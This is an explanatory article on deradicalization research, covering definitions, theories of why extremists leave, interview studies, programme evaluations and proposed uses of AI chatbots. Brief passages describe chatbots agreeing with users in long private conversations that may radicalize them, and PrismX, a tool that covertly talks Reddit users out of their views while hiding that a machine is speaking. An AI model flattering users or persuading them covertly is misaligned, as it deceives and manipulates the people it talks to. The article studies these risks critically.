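# Deradicalization research and the use of AI to change extremists' beliefs

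## What deradicalization means and what AI is being asked to do

Deradicalization is the process of giving up beliefs that justify violence for a political, religious or social cause. People also use the word for programmes that try to bring this about, which governments and charities run for prisoners, returning fighters and members of far-right groups. In the 1980s, Italy and Spain offered jailed militants a way out of armed groups without trying to change their beliefs. After the attacks of September 2001, Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and other states tried to change their prisoners' beliefs as well. The use of chatbots for this purpose is recent and so far limited.

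Part of the interest in using AI for deradicalization comes from worry about what chatbots already do. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from ISD, a research institute that tracks extremism, describes private chatbot conversations as a new setting for radicalization. They are one-to-one, they can go on for months, no other person sees them, and many of the chatbots tend to agree with the user. If such a conversation can help radicalize someone, a better one might help someone leave extremism.

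### Three terms

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold beliefs that justify violence. Disengagement means stopping violent or group activity, whether or not the beliefs change. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization*, the criminologist Andrew Silke (2011) describes a prisoner in a British jail who had disengaged without deradicalizing. The prisoner still held that "the cause is a moral cause" but no longer thought violence was the best way to serve it. This leaves open whether the prisoner would return to violence if it seemed useful again.

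Researchers define disengagement and deradicalization differently. *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010) counts a member who gives up attacks for a non-violent role in the same organisation as disengaged. RAND's *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* (Angel Rabasa and colleagues, 2010) does not, because someone in a supporting role still helps the group use violence. RAND's definition of deradicalization requires an Islamist to give up both the justification for killing civilians and opposition to democracy and civil liberties. The political scientist Omar Ashour uses the word only for changes in attitudes to violence and calls the acceptance of democratic norms "moderation". Zachary Abuza, who studies militancy in Southeast Asia, expected a typical graduate of Indonesia's programme to still want Islamic law and remain unfriendly to non-Muslims. Such a graduate would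 not be deradicalized by RAND's definition but might be by Ashour's. Ashour's narrower definition is easier to defend, because many peaceful people hold illiberal views.

### Behaviour or belief

Silke thinks the state should aim to change behaviour, and that a programme has done enough if it stops people committing violence. His models are two prison schemes that did not try to change prisoners' beliefs. From 1982 Spain offered early release to prisoners who had not been convicted of causing death or serious injury, provided they renounced violence, broke with their organisation, promised to obey the law and acknowledged the suffering they had caused. Italy's dissociation law of 1987 let prisoners work outside the prison if they showed remorse, confessed fully and broke with their group. Silke adds that in Northern Ireland nobody proposed sending moderate republicans into the jails to correct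 the views of Irish Republican Army (IRA) members, because nobody thought it would work. Martin McGuinness, a former IRA chief of staff, still went on to serve in government.

The Italians and Spaniards who applied to these schemes had already decided to leave, a limit that Silke partly concedes. The schemes therefore show the value of offering a way out to people who want one, but they give little guidance on prisoners who don't. Still, the psychologist John Horgan interviewed dozens of former terrorists and concluded that all had disengaged and none had truly deradicalized, which at least suggests that people can give up terrorism without changing their beliefs.

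Liberal states punish acts but protect opinions, even ugly ones, and *Revisiting the De-Radicalisation or Disengagement Debate* (Clubb, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) notes that some critics question whether a government may legitimately try to change a person's beliefs at all. Official British schemes have shifted towards disengagement, which Jonathan Hall, who reviews the country's terrorism laws, sees as an admission that "seeking to change a person's beliefs is a perilous endeavour" (quoted in UnHerd, 2021). Behaviour is also easier to observe than belief. A prisoner who can win release by recanting has every reason to recant, and the assessor has only the prisoner's words and conduct to go on.

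RAND's researchers accept the point about measurement but still take the other side. They use rational choice theory's distinction between what a person wants and the circumstances in which they pursue it. Changed circumstances alone can cause disengagement, as when policing makes violence riskier or a job makes peace more rewarding. The militant then stays out only while peace has a higher expected value than fighting, and a lost job or a new war can reverse that. Deradicalization changes what the person wants, so the same shock no longer makes fighting the better choice. RAND adds that Islamist militants, who see their cause as a religious duty, may respond less than others to money and work, and that an unchallenged ideology will keep attracting recruits after any one group has died. In *The Disengagement and Deradicalization Debate*, written with the Islamic State fighters and families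 held in northeast Syria in mind, Speckhard and Ellenberg also argue that real rehabilitation requires both disengagement and deradicalization.

A change of belief may plausibly make people less likely to return to extremist activity, but there is hardly any data to settle the question. After a year-long pilot study, Horgan and Braddock found no programme with explicit criteria for success and little data that outsiders could corroborate. Popp, Canna and Day (2020), in *Common Characteristics of “Successful” Deradicalization Programs of the Past*, reviewed 30 programmes. Five aimed at disengagement, nine at deradicalization and sixteen at both, yet almost all worked in practice as disengagement programmes, because their organisers judged them by reoffending, falling membership or less violence. Such measures can show that graduates stayed out of trouble, but not that a change of belief was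 the reason.

*A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, treats disengagement as the final aim and attitude change as one of several ways to reach it. This seems the most workable position, partly because changes in behaviour can also lead to changes in belief. RAND describes three ways in which outward compliance may become conviction. Peaceful conduct may become a habit. People who act against their convictions feel discomfort, which they may relieve by adjusting those convictions. And people who have to keep justifying a new way of life may unintentionally begin to argue the matter through in private.

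### What programmes contain

Practitioners classify their work by how involved a person is in extremism. Primary prevention addresses the general public, such as through school lessons. Secondary prevention is for people whom a teacher, a relative or the police think at risk. Tertiary prevention is for people already involved, in prison or afterwards. Deradicalization in the strict sense belongs to tertiary work, because practitioners can assume that a person holds extremist beliefs only at that level. The levels overlap, and Champion (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* that people who leave violence sometimes return to it. Still, evidence from one level does not carry over to the next. A conversation that helps a curious teenager may have no effect on a man who has spent ten years in an armed group.

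A typical tertiary programme combines mentoring, religious or ideological discussion, psychological therapy, help with work and education, and support for the family. In a separate summary of the field, CREST favours a broad range of help fitted to the individual. The usual method is case management, in which staff assess each person's needs and risks, draw up a plan, deliver the help and review the result.

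The mix varies a great deal between programmes, and Horgan and Braddock describe two examples. Yemen's Religious Dialogue Committee, founded in 2002, relied mainly on argument. The judge Hamoud al-Hitar and his fellow scholars met five to seven prisoners at a time and disputed their reading of the Qur'an over several weeks. Prisoners who renounced violence went free, with some training and help finding a job. Saudi Arabia built a much larger programme around a similar core. In its six-week course, two clerics and a social scientist teach up to twenty prisoners, who then sit an exam and a psychological evaluation. Those who pass move to a centre with sport, art therapy and communal living, and later get help with work, housing and transport. The ministry arranges family visits and holds the family financially and socially responsible if the graduate returns to terrorism.

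When a programme like the Saudi one seems to succeed, it is very hard to tell which part was responsible. Silke suspects that the early release and the jobs had more effect than the clerics did.

### Needs, narratives and networks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has developed an influential theory of extremism. In *To the Fringe and Back* (2017), Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues argue that a person's needs ordinarily keep one another in check. For example, the wish to stay alive restrains the wish for glory in battle. Extremism starts when one need overwhelms the others. In violent extremism, they argue, this is the need for significance, the desire to matter and to merit respect. Personal humiliation, an insult to one's group or the chance to become a hero can arouse this need.

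The need for significance does not by itself lead to violence, since people also meet it through science, sport or charity. A narrative connects the need to violence by supplying a grand cause, a culprit to blame and a justification for using force, and it often dehumanizes the intended victims. A network of friends, relatives or leaders then vouches for the narrative and rewards those who act on it with admiration. Such a network is usual but not necessary. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had none and worked out their justifications alone.

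Leaving extremism involves the same factors as joining. Militants in their thirties start to miss a career, a family and a safe place to live, or they find backstabbing and menial chores in the group instead of glory. New companions help, as do skills that let a person earn respect in ordinary ways. But the new life has to be a good enough replacement for the old one. In a HuffPost article from around 2014, Kruglanski's team recalled former members of the Tamil Tigers, Sri Lanka's defeated separatist army, who complained that new jobs such as translating were nowhere near as exciting as the war.

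If a cleric or a chatbot tries to change only the narrative, then on this theory the person still needs to matter and would lose the one thing that met that need, so they have a strong motive to reject even a sound argument. If the argument persuades them, they go back to friends who admire the old view and may shun anyone who drops it. Strong resistance at the start is therefore likely, as is frequent relapse later or a switch to another violent narrative that serves the same need. *Identity Optionality and the Equal-Alternative Narrative Model* raises the further possibility that there is no separate belief to refute, if an ideology is the stock of stories, symbols and roles from which people build an identity.

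Argument may still help. Kruglanski's team expects theological debate to be better received once a detainee has another source of respect, and people who trust their own judgement depend less on what their friends think. The theory is also rather hard to refute, because an hour of patient attention might itself make a lonely person feel significant. A successful conversation would therefore not prove that addressing the narrative alone was enough. Conspiracy theories nevertheless provide a useful test. Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Terrorism and Conspiracy Theories*, argue that such theories serve the same need for significance, name a culprit, and move believers away from sceptical relatives towards a community of the like-minded. If that is right, facts and arguments alone should have little lasting effect on conspiracy believers either.

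### Four jobs for a machine

"AI for deradicalization" covers at least four different activities, and they carry different risks.

The most modest use of AI is referral, in which the system detects or is told about a problem and passes the person to human help. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, plans to do this for chatbot users who show signs of extremism, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). According to an analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, existing online schemes can find people and redirect them, but people in the early stages are often ambivalent or afraid of stigma, and their willingness to talk fades before a practitioner with a full caseload can reply. A chatbot could keep the conversation going in the meantime. In terms of Kruglanski's theory, referral tries to supply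 a new network without trying to change the narrative.

AI could also assist the caseworker by summarising conversations, flagging risks or helping to design an evaluation. *AI as Decision Support in P/CVE Evaluation* (P/CVE stands for preventing and countering violent extremism) compares an evaluation plan generated by Microsoft's Copilot with the published external evaluation of a real prevention programme. It finds such tools useful for quick early drafts, but only where people stay in charge of the process. The main danger of using AI this way is that a busy official will trust a wrong assessment without checking it.

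Open argument is more ambitious. The user knows they are talking to a machine and knows its purpose, and the machine responds to the user's own reasons with facts and counter-arguments. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model debate conspiracy believers. This kind of conversation, a debunking dialogue, addresses the narrative and little else.

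Covert persuasion hides who is speaking, that the speaker is a machine, or what the speaker wants. Before the current chatbots existed, Marcellino, Magnuson and colleagues studied the use of automated social media accounts to fight violent extremism in *Counter-Radicalization Bot Research*. Covert persuasion has since become cheap. Neowin's *Ideological warfare* reports on PrismX, a tool that a college student built to talk supposed extremists on Reddit out of their views. The student presented it partly as a warning of what less scrupulous people could do with more money.

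Real products combine these jobs. ThroughLine plans to offer a chatbot that replies to the user as well as a referral. Aldous, a chatbot for former militants in Southeast Asia, talks with them and sends risk profiles to their caseworkers. The success of each function should be judged separately. A referral succeeds if the person turns up and stays, a risk profile if it is accurate, and an argument if it changes the person's belief and the change lasts.

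Official guidance still lags behind. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the European security organisation OSCE, calls for good-practice materials grounded in human rights and the principle of doing no harm. In September 2026, Millar's *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* still listed safeguards for practitioners among the work to be done.

### How to tell whether something worked

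Suppose fifty people talk to a chatbot for a month and their support for violence falls. The chatbot may have caused the drop, or a ceasefire that began in the third week may have. Researchers therefore use a control group of comparable people who do not receive the treatment, and whose scores show what would have happened anyway. They form the groups by random assignment, letting chance alone decide who joins which, so that the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If people choose for themselves, those who already want to change will tend to pick the treatment, as the Italian prisoners did.

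Clubb and colleagues had members of the British public read a newspaper-style story about a scheme for returning Islamic State fighters. They randomly varied whether the story called it a "de-radicalisation" or a "disengagement and desistance" programme, and whether it promised to change radical ideology or to give practical support. The rest of the story was the same, so any differences in the answers beyond chance must come from the wording. The deradicalization wording made people slightly more willing to support the scheme but less inclined to think it would work.

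A control group also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when someone measures them again. Part of any extreme score is a bad day or a burst of anger, and that part seldom repeats itself. If two measurements have the same average and spread and a correlation of r, the expected second score is

average + r × (first score − average).

If the average score is 50 and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.7, a person who first scores 80 can be expected to score 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71 the second time, a drop of nine points without any treatment. Such drops will be common in programmes that enrol people at their angriest.

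Effect size puts results from different scales into a common unit. The version that matters most here is d:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the treated group averages 60, the control group 70 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is −0.5; researchers often drop the minus sign and report a reduction of 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average treated person would then stand lower than about 69 per cent of the control group. Most of the two groups would still overlap.

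Persistence is the share of an immediate change that remains at a later follow-up. If a belief falls by 20 points right after a conversation and is still 15 points below its starting level two months later, persistence is 75 per cent. Persistence can be high even when the initial change is tiny. It may also be overestimated if people who have returned to their old views are the least willing to answer the follow-up survey.

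## Interviews with people who left and with those who helped them

Most of what researchers know about leaving extremism comes from asking people who have done it. For a review of work published since 2017, CREST's researchers screened more than 83,000 documents, coded 95 reports and judged only 29 good enough for a full thematic analysis. Most of the 29 rely on interviews, autobiographies or case studies, and comparison groups are rare. Such accounts show what people remember as important but can't establish what caused them to leave. They are rather discouraging for anyone hoping to argue extremists out of their views.

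### What drove people out

Researchers divide the reasons for leaving into push factors, meaning bad experiences inside the group, and pull factors, meaning attractions outside it such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty. *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographies by people involved in terrorist groups and found that push factors played a large part in the decision more often than pull factors. The writers commonly complained about the group's strategy or actions, its leaders and members, dull daily tasks and burnout. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the reasons they gave least often, according to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*.

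Barrelle (2014), in *Pro-Integration*, reached a similar ranking from interviews with 22 people who had left jihadist, far-right, Tamil separatist, left-wing and radical environmentalist groups. Each person's main reason for leaving scored three points, a secondary reason two and a lesser reason one. Disappointment with leaders ranked highest, followed by disappointment with other members and then burnout. Loss of belief in the group's ideas ranked below all three, and below revulsion at the group's violence.

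Some of the grievances sound small. Bari, a convert in a jihadist group, lent his sheikh a car. The sheikh reversed it into a truck as Bari watched, then handed back the keys and did not offer to pay. Later, Bari's elderly mother-in-law got lost in a crowd in Saudi Arabia, and a comrade laughed at him for worrying. Bari had been due to go on to Pakistan for military training, but after this and similar incidents he pulled out. Freya, who joined a far-right group at sixteen, still believed in its ideas when she started to become disillusioned. The drinking and backstabbing wore her out, and she was upset to discover that many members did not believe in the ideas at all.

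Reasons for leaving vary by group. In *Suburban Bliss or Disillusionment*, a study of 27 accounts of leaving Islamic State, most people left because they found its violence excessive and could not cope with the effects. Few left because of events in their lives at home. However, CREST's reviewers found that becoming a parent may stop someone from taking part in violence without changing their ideology.

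Contact with a supposed enemy sometimes changed beliefs directly. Rick, another of Barrelle's interviewees from the far right, travelled to South Africa, where a black man robbed him at gunpoint but did not shoot. This confused Rick, who would have fired in the man's place. Later he ran out of money, and a black man at his hostel shared meals with him for a week. After that, Rick could no longer hold on to his beliefs about who the enemy was. RAND's *Violent Extremism in America* describes similar encounters, some accidental and some arranged, and the fifteen former extremists in *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* (2026) also reported humanizing experiences with people from other groups. An experience like Rick's contradicts the ideology as directly as any argument could, without anyone trying to win a debate.

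### Why disillusioned members stay

Many people stay in a group for years after becoming disillusioned with it. *Why do women leave the far right?*, from the University of Oslo, describes interviews with 21 women who had left American white supremacist groups. The women stayed because they believed in the cause, had friends and partners in the group, or saw no safe way out. Then something led them to imagine leaving, often violence that reached their children. They also needed a reason to think that life outside was possible, which might come from a new friend, a college course or getting to know someone who was Jewish, gay or black.

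Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, in *Turning away from terrorism* (2014), explain such delays with a model that the psychologist Caryl Rusbult first tested on personal relationships:

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments.

Satisfaction is how far the rewards of membership, minus its drawbacks, exceed what the member expected. Alternatives are how good the member's other options in life are. Investments are what ties the person to the group, such as friendships, years of effort and the threat of punishment for leaving. Even a very dissatisfied member may stay because all their friends are in the group and no employer outside would hire them. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, with 11,582 participants, supports the model. But most of the evidence comes from areas such as romances, jobs and hobbies, so applying the model to armed groups is still mostly an analogy.

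The model does fit the finding by CREST's reviewers that disillusionment may not lead someone to leave unless they also see a chance to leave safely and for good. It also fits *Contextualizing Disengagement* (2020), one of the few studies with a comparison group, which compares 25 American far-right extremists who left with 25 who did not. Extremist relatives, poor prospects and past convictions determined which push and pull factors could help a person leave.

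### Who is missing from the interviews

Most of this research does not include people who stayed, which weakens its main finding. If loyal members complain about their leaders as often as those who leave, bad leadership does not explain why people go. *Why they leave* partly addresses this by comparing people who chose to go with people who had no choice, for instance because they were in prison. But it draws on memoirs, and people who write memoirs are unusual too.

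The interviewees also come from a narrow pool. RAND found its subjects through two organisations that work against extremism, and none of the subjects was still active in extremism. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Domestic Radicalization and Deradicalization* (2022), which summarises the study, 20 of the 32 people it covered had left a radical organisation and changed their views, and 12 of those 20 were now helping others do the same. Tore Bjørgo, who set up the first Exit project for the far right in Norway in 1997, notes on the website of the research network VORTEX that few former extremists are willing to talk to the many researchers who want to interview them.

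Memory and self-interest affect what interviewees say. Barrelle spoke to people between one and 23 years after they had left. Altier and colleagues warn that former terrorists may use their accounts to pursue political goals, sensationalize events or justify themselves. Kalim, whose jihadist group assigned him to carry out a lethal attack in Australia, insisted both in court and to Barrelle that he had never meant to go through with it. He had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

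It is hard to know which way these biases skew the results. Some people may understate the role of doctrine because blaming a corrupt leader is easier than admitting they believed something monstrous. Others may overstate it, especially if they now give talks about their past, because a change of belief makes a better story than leaving because they were exhausted and had a new baby.

### When beliefs changed

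According to Peace Science Digest, the writers cited loss of faith in the ideology as a factor in only 29 per cent of the decisions to leave described in the autobiographies.

All 22 people Barrelle interviewed had stopped their involvement. Judging by their beliefs at the time of the interview, Barrelle found that 69 per cent had also deradicalized, 22 per cent had not, and 9 per cent had done so conditionally, meaning that they would consider radical methods again if the political situation deteriorated. The last two categories amount to about seven people. Barrelle's definition of deradicalization was demanding, since it required people to accept that others may hold different views. The sample also included non-violent environmental activists, who said they had never abandoned their basic principles, so these percentages may not hold for armed groups.

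The two studies cover different people and use different definitions, so their figures cannot simply be combined. My best rough estimate is that beliefs change before people leave in a minority of cases, after they leave in many others, and never in perhaps a fifth to a third.

*Why White Supremacist Women Become Disillusioned, and Why They Leave* (Latif, Blee and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats neither belief nor action as reliably coming first.

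Kalim left because he could not bring himself to do what the group asked, but he told Barrelle that his views were "still pretty much the same". He was lonely, felt he belonged nowhere in Australia, and said he would "absolutely" rejoin the group if it could be as it was in its early days. Some released Indonesian prisoners seem closer to the fragile disengagement that RAND warned about. In a study described by Stratsea, a website on Southeast Asian affairs, eight said they needed only the government's permission to take up arms again.

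Even committed ideologues sometimes change their minds late. IPAC's *An Indonesian Deradicalisation Program that Works* (2024) describes how a unit of Detachment 88, Indonesia's counter-terrorism police, changed how a group of hardline prisoners thought about violent jihad. The unit chose its prisoners carefully, gave them sustained personal attention and supplied selected religious reading. Julie Chernov Hwang, who conducted more than 100 interviews with Indonesian Islamists, sounds more sceptical in Carnegie Council's *Why Terrorists Quit in Indonesia* (2018): "Don't try to overhaul someone's worldview." But she also advises focusing any deradicalization on the use of violence, which is roughly what the police unit did.

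Barrelle concluded that lasting disengagement depends on how well a person connects with the rest of society, which she called "pro-integration". Her model covers five areas of life: social relations, coping, identity, ideology and action orientation (the methods a person uses or supports, and whether they take part in society). A person's engagement in each area may be minimal, cautious or positive, and may differ between areas. Barrelle calls the model tentative. Having friends and a job may make it easier to accept others' views, and the reverse may also be true.

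### How practitioners earn trust

An offer of help is more likely to succeed if it comes from someone the person trusts. Morrison, Silke and colleagues (2021), in *The role of (dis)trust in disengagement and deradicalisation*, describe trust as a filter, because people may accept a way out from one source and reject the same offer from another. In 22 of RAND's American cases, somebody helped the person leave. The helpers included partners, friends, children, journalists, therapists and even people who were still radical.

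*Researchers spoke with 24 former terrorists. Here's what they found* (Loesi, 2025) describes interviews with 24 Indonesians who had served between 11 months and 15 years in prison, mostly for offences linked to Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian militant network, or to Islamic State. More than half said that the bond with their caseworker was a turning point. All 24 had given up violence, so the interviews cannot show how many prisoners formed such a bond but returned to violence.

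Practitioners' accounts suggest that the work begins with contact that the person is free to refuse. Pressure can backfire, and some of RAND's interviewees said that punitive police action had made them more extreme. Prison complicates this because inmates are not there by choice. CREST's reviewers nevertheless found that prison often helps people leave extremist groups by giving them time to reflect, distance from the group and access to programmes. But Loesi's interviewees had seen fellow prisoners become more radical in the company of other extremists, so the effect of prison depends heavily on who people are held with.

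The practitioner then has to be clear about confidentiality. People will not speak frankly if they expect every remark to reach the police, but a mentor who learns of a planned attack has to report it. Mentors therefore cannot safely promise total secrecy, and it is better to explain the limits at the start. Marsden and Lewis, who reviewed research on case management, advise agencies to agree in advance on how they will share sensitive information. Independence from the state may matter less than one would expect. Indonesia's caseworkers have government connections, but many of Loesi's interviewees came to trust them.

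Practical help usually comes before argument. According to Stratsea, Indonesian prison officers start with informal talk about family and life before militancy, and only later steer prisoners towards sessions on theology and nationalism. Eight of Loesi's interviewees named money as their biggest worry after release. Marsden's *Reintegrating Extremists* points out that even a motivated person may struggle to open a bank account. Caseworkers help with identity papers, health coverage and driving licences, and try to persuade the neighbours that the returning prisoner is no longer a threat. One woman who had planned a suicide bombing said she knew she had to change when her community accepted her.

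All this takes months. Loesi describes the six months before release and the six months after it as especially important, partly because the old group is also trying to win the person back. A former member of Jemaah Islamiyah said that an old comrade "kept calling and preaching" until he blocked the number. British officials did not persist with Ali Harbi Ali, who later murdered the MP David Amess. An independent report published by the UK government found that he hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and that none of the further meetings the police had commissioned took place. The report adds that a better-run intervention might not have prevented the murder.

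### Former extremists and clerics as mentors

A cleric has the standing to tell people who see violence as a religious duty that they have misread their religion. Singapore and Malaysia use religious counsellors. In Malaysia, they assess a detainee's beliefs, discuss concepts such as jihad and martyrdom, and then try to correct the detainee's understanding of them. RSIS's *Reintegrating Extremists in Southeast Asia* presents this work favourably, but both its authors are counsellors with Singapore's Religious Rehabilitation Group.

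Noor Huda Ismail, an Indonesian who works with former militants, told the Los Angeles Times that lectures will fail if prisoners think the clerics are stooges of the state. Ismail added that some terrorists are "clueless about religion" and joined because of their friends or because the military side looked cool. A theological discussion would be wasted on them. Clerics therefore seem most useful for the minority who care about doctrine, and only if they respect the cleric. This may be why the Indonesian police unit chose its prisoners so carefully.

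Former extremists, whom practitioners call "formers", know the group from the inside and show that leaving is possible. All 24 of Loesi's interviewees were willing to help others quit, and one said of active militants, "They trust us more than they trust the government." Mentoring others may also help formers stay out themselves, according to the studies that CREST reviewed.

There is little evidence that former extremists ("formers") do better than other mentors. CREST's reviewers found no clear-cut evaluation of formers' effect. For *On the Role of Formers in Violent Extremism Tertiary Prevention Programs*, McBride, Stern and Spurrell (2025) brought together twelve American experts who had worked with formers. The experts supported involving formers only with heavy caveats about qualifications, training and the scope of the work, and the literature offered minimal support for involving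 them.

Clubb, Sengfelder and colleagues (2024), in *Standards for Employing Formers in P/CVE*, add that a violent past does not automatically make someone credible or suited to the job. Formers can undermine a programme, and the work can hurt them if an employer or journalist exploits their story or if retelling it revives old trauma. Clubb's team still thinks a ban would be unrealistic, since many programmes will use formers regardless. The team consulted 72 practitioners, academics and formers to draw up minimum standards for hiring, pay and support. This approach seems sensible, because a violent past alone is a poor qualification, but a former with training and supervision may make a good mentor.

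### What a chatbot could supply

A chatbot can supply patience more easily than the other ingredients. It can reply at three in the morning, return to the same grievance for the tenth time and follow up after a missed appointment. It can also explain how to replace lost identity papers or apply for a job. It may be a safer first contact than an office visit for someone who fears reprisals from the group. Although a chatbot can discuss doctrine at any length, the interviews suggest it might do better to ask about the leaders, the comrades and the tedium of daily life, because doubts more often begin with them.

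A chatbot cannot supply a job, a flat or friends, or vouch for someone to the neighbours in person. In Rusbult's model, it may help a member notice how dissatisfied they are, but it can do little by itself to improve their alternatives to staying. Loesi found that caseworkers and their contacts could replace the militant social circle, but a chatbot has no contacts to introduce.

The effect of kindness is harder for a chatbot to reproduce. The black man in the South African hostel gave part of his own food to Rick, who despised black people, and his generosity was evidence against Rick's beliefs about them. A chatbot gives up nothing by being friendly and doesn't belong to a group the user hates, so its friendliness isn't evidence against the user's beliefs about that group. It also has no militant past or religious standing, and claiming either would be covert persuasion. Confidentiality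 depends on the system's operator, who can read the conversations, and the user can't easily check what the operator does with them.

A chatbot might be more useful to relatives. In 19 of RAND's 32 cases, people recalled failed attempts to help them, most of which involved family members. Families often have the trust an outsider would need months to earn, but may not know what to say. A chatbot could help a mother prepare for a difficult conversation with her son without the son having to trust a machine.

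## Evaluations of deradicalization programmes

People who have left extremism can describe what they think helped them, but testing whether it did requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the help. Few such comparisons exist. A German police survey published in 2016 counted more than 2,000 prevention projects in Germany alone. *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism* (Jugl, Lösel and colleagues, 2021) screened about 14,000 reports from around the world and found only nine usable evaluations.

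### Nine evaluations, two of them on former fighters

Jugl's team included programmes against any kind of extremism, for anyone from schoolchildren to prisoners, and even accepted studies without a control group. The average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.26 to 0.74. Programmes against ordinary youth violence, which researchers have studied far more, have effects of a similar size.

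Most of the nine evaluations concern prevention rather than deradicalization. The participants included German pupils aged about 14, Muslim teenagers in the Netherlands, and Americans who volunteered to cook for homeless people. The only randomized trial tested a lecture for students in Pakistan. Two evaluations covered only people who were already radicalized, and both are of the same Sri Lankan programme. A third, from Kenya, included some members of the militant group al-Shabaab. Jugl and colleagues report a separate average for tertiary programmes, d = 0.54, but it combines only the two Sri Lankan results.

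The individual effects ranged from a harmful 0.59 to a beneficial 1.48, so the average is a poor predictor of any one programme's effect. Both extremes came from versions of the same course, which teaches people to recognise the value in opposing views. In the Kenyan version, about two dozen people spent four days on films, discussion and exercises such as role play. Their attitudes improved a great deal (d = 1.09), but their scores for behaviour, apparently a measure of how they handled conflict, got worse. Neither figure is reliable, because the study had so few people and no control group, but measuring only attitudes would have made the course look very successful.

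Five of the nine evaluations had no control group. Researchers compared participants' scores before and after the programme, so regression to the mean, outside events or a wish to please the trainers may explain part of the improvement.

### Casework, young people and prisons

Case management is the usual method of tertiary programmes, yet there is no good evidence on whether it works. In *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, Lewis and Marsden (2025) summarise their Campbell Collaboration systematic review. They analysed 47 studies and found no robust evaluation of impact. The studies do give a fair idea of how to run such a programme, though a well-run programme may still have no effect on beliefs or behaviour. Agencies have to cooperate, staff need expertise and enough money, and clients need to trust them. Political pressure and too much attention to risk make this harder.

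A further review, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, December 2025), covers work outside the criminal justice system with people up to the age of 19 who are at risk of radicalization or already radicalized. Only one of the 29 relevant studies, by Kolbe (2019), had a design strong enough to measure an effect. The young people in Kolbe's study attended group sessions, and those who also received individual support at home were less likely to join a violent extremist group (odds ratio 0.18).

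An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. If 30 in every 100 young people joined an extremist group after group sessions alone, an odds ratio of 0.18 would mean that about 7 in 100 joined when they also had home support. However, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.90, or from 2 to 28 in 100 in this example. The reviewers rated the study's risk of bias as serious and concluded that there was too little evidence to judge effectiveness. They add that this does not mean current programmes are ineffective, or that prosecution would work better.

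*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* (Hassan et al.) used less strict inclusion criteria and found 17 studies of tertiary programmes published up to 2019. Programmes that tried to change beliefs were harder to run and on average less effective than those that aimed at disengagement and a return to society. The studies most often described education, job training and social activities as successful. Religious teaching and online challenges to extremist ideology did less well. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 largely confirmed these findings. Two of the 17 studies, both from ISD, examined one-to-one online conversations, which are probably the closest human equivalent of a deradicalization chatbot.

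These findings fit the interviews, in which doctrine was seldom the main reason for leaving. But Hassan's team had to summarise the studies in words, relying largely on what each study's authors described as successful. The team warns that serious flaws in the methods reduce confidence in the conclusions. Job training may also look better simply because a certificate is easier to obtain and record than a change of belief.

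Prison programmes have a similar record. Basra (2022), in *Review of Evidence*, examined 34 studies, none of them a randomized trial of a programme. Of the 32 that assessed detainees, 27 concerned jihadists and only two included far-right prisoners. Basra judged Sri Lanka's programme the most effective and called those in Saudi Arabia and Pakistan promising, though no outsider has verified the results reported for those two. Hassan and Jugl also drew on research from Sri Lanka, so any agreement between the reviews is partly due to their reliance on the same programme.

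### The rehabilitation of former Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers (Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or LTTE) fought the Sri Lankan state from 1983 until their defeat in May 2009. The government then held nearly 12,000 suspected members in rehabilitation centres. Officials excluded senior figures from the programme because they assumed these figures would undermine the others' progress. According to Basra, the programme ran for two years and covered education, job training, therapy, family and social life, spiritual and religious activity, recreation, and work with the wider community.

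*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018) compared 490 detainees who received the full programme with 111 who received a minimal version. The minimal version consisted of recreation, family contact and meditation, so the full programme mainly added lessons, job training and therapy. Detainees could study subjects ranging from mathematics to motor mechanics. Many badly needed schooling, since 10 to 25 per cent had difficulty reading or writing Tamil and more than half could not speak Sinhalese or English. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* adds that successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, acted as mentors and talked about how to succeed in life without terrorism.

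Little of this involved arguing about Tamil independence. *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) calls this approach implicit deradicalization, because staff offer other ways to gain respect instead of confronting the ideology. It contrasts this with the explicit approach of the clerics in Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

At the start and end of one year, the detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and feelings of insignificance. Support for extremism fell more among those in the full programme than among those in the minimal one. Jugl's team calculated the difference as d = 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.71), which means the average person in the full programme would be less extreme than about 66 per cent of people in the minimal one. In an early analysis of a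 small group of detainees, Kruglanski's team had found that support for armed struggle fell over about nine months among those in the programme but not in a matched control group.

The minimal group makes this study much more informative than a before-and-after comparison, because both groups lived through the end of the war and a year of detention. But people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Those in the full programme were about four years younger on average (25 versus 29), and the groups may have differed in other ways that affected how their views changed. The study also cannot show whether the lessons, the job training, the therapy or the film stars mattered most.

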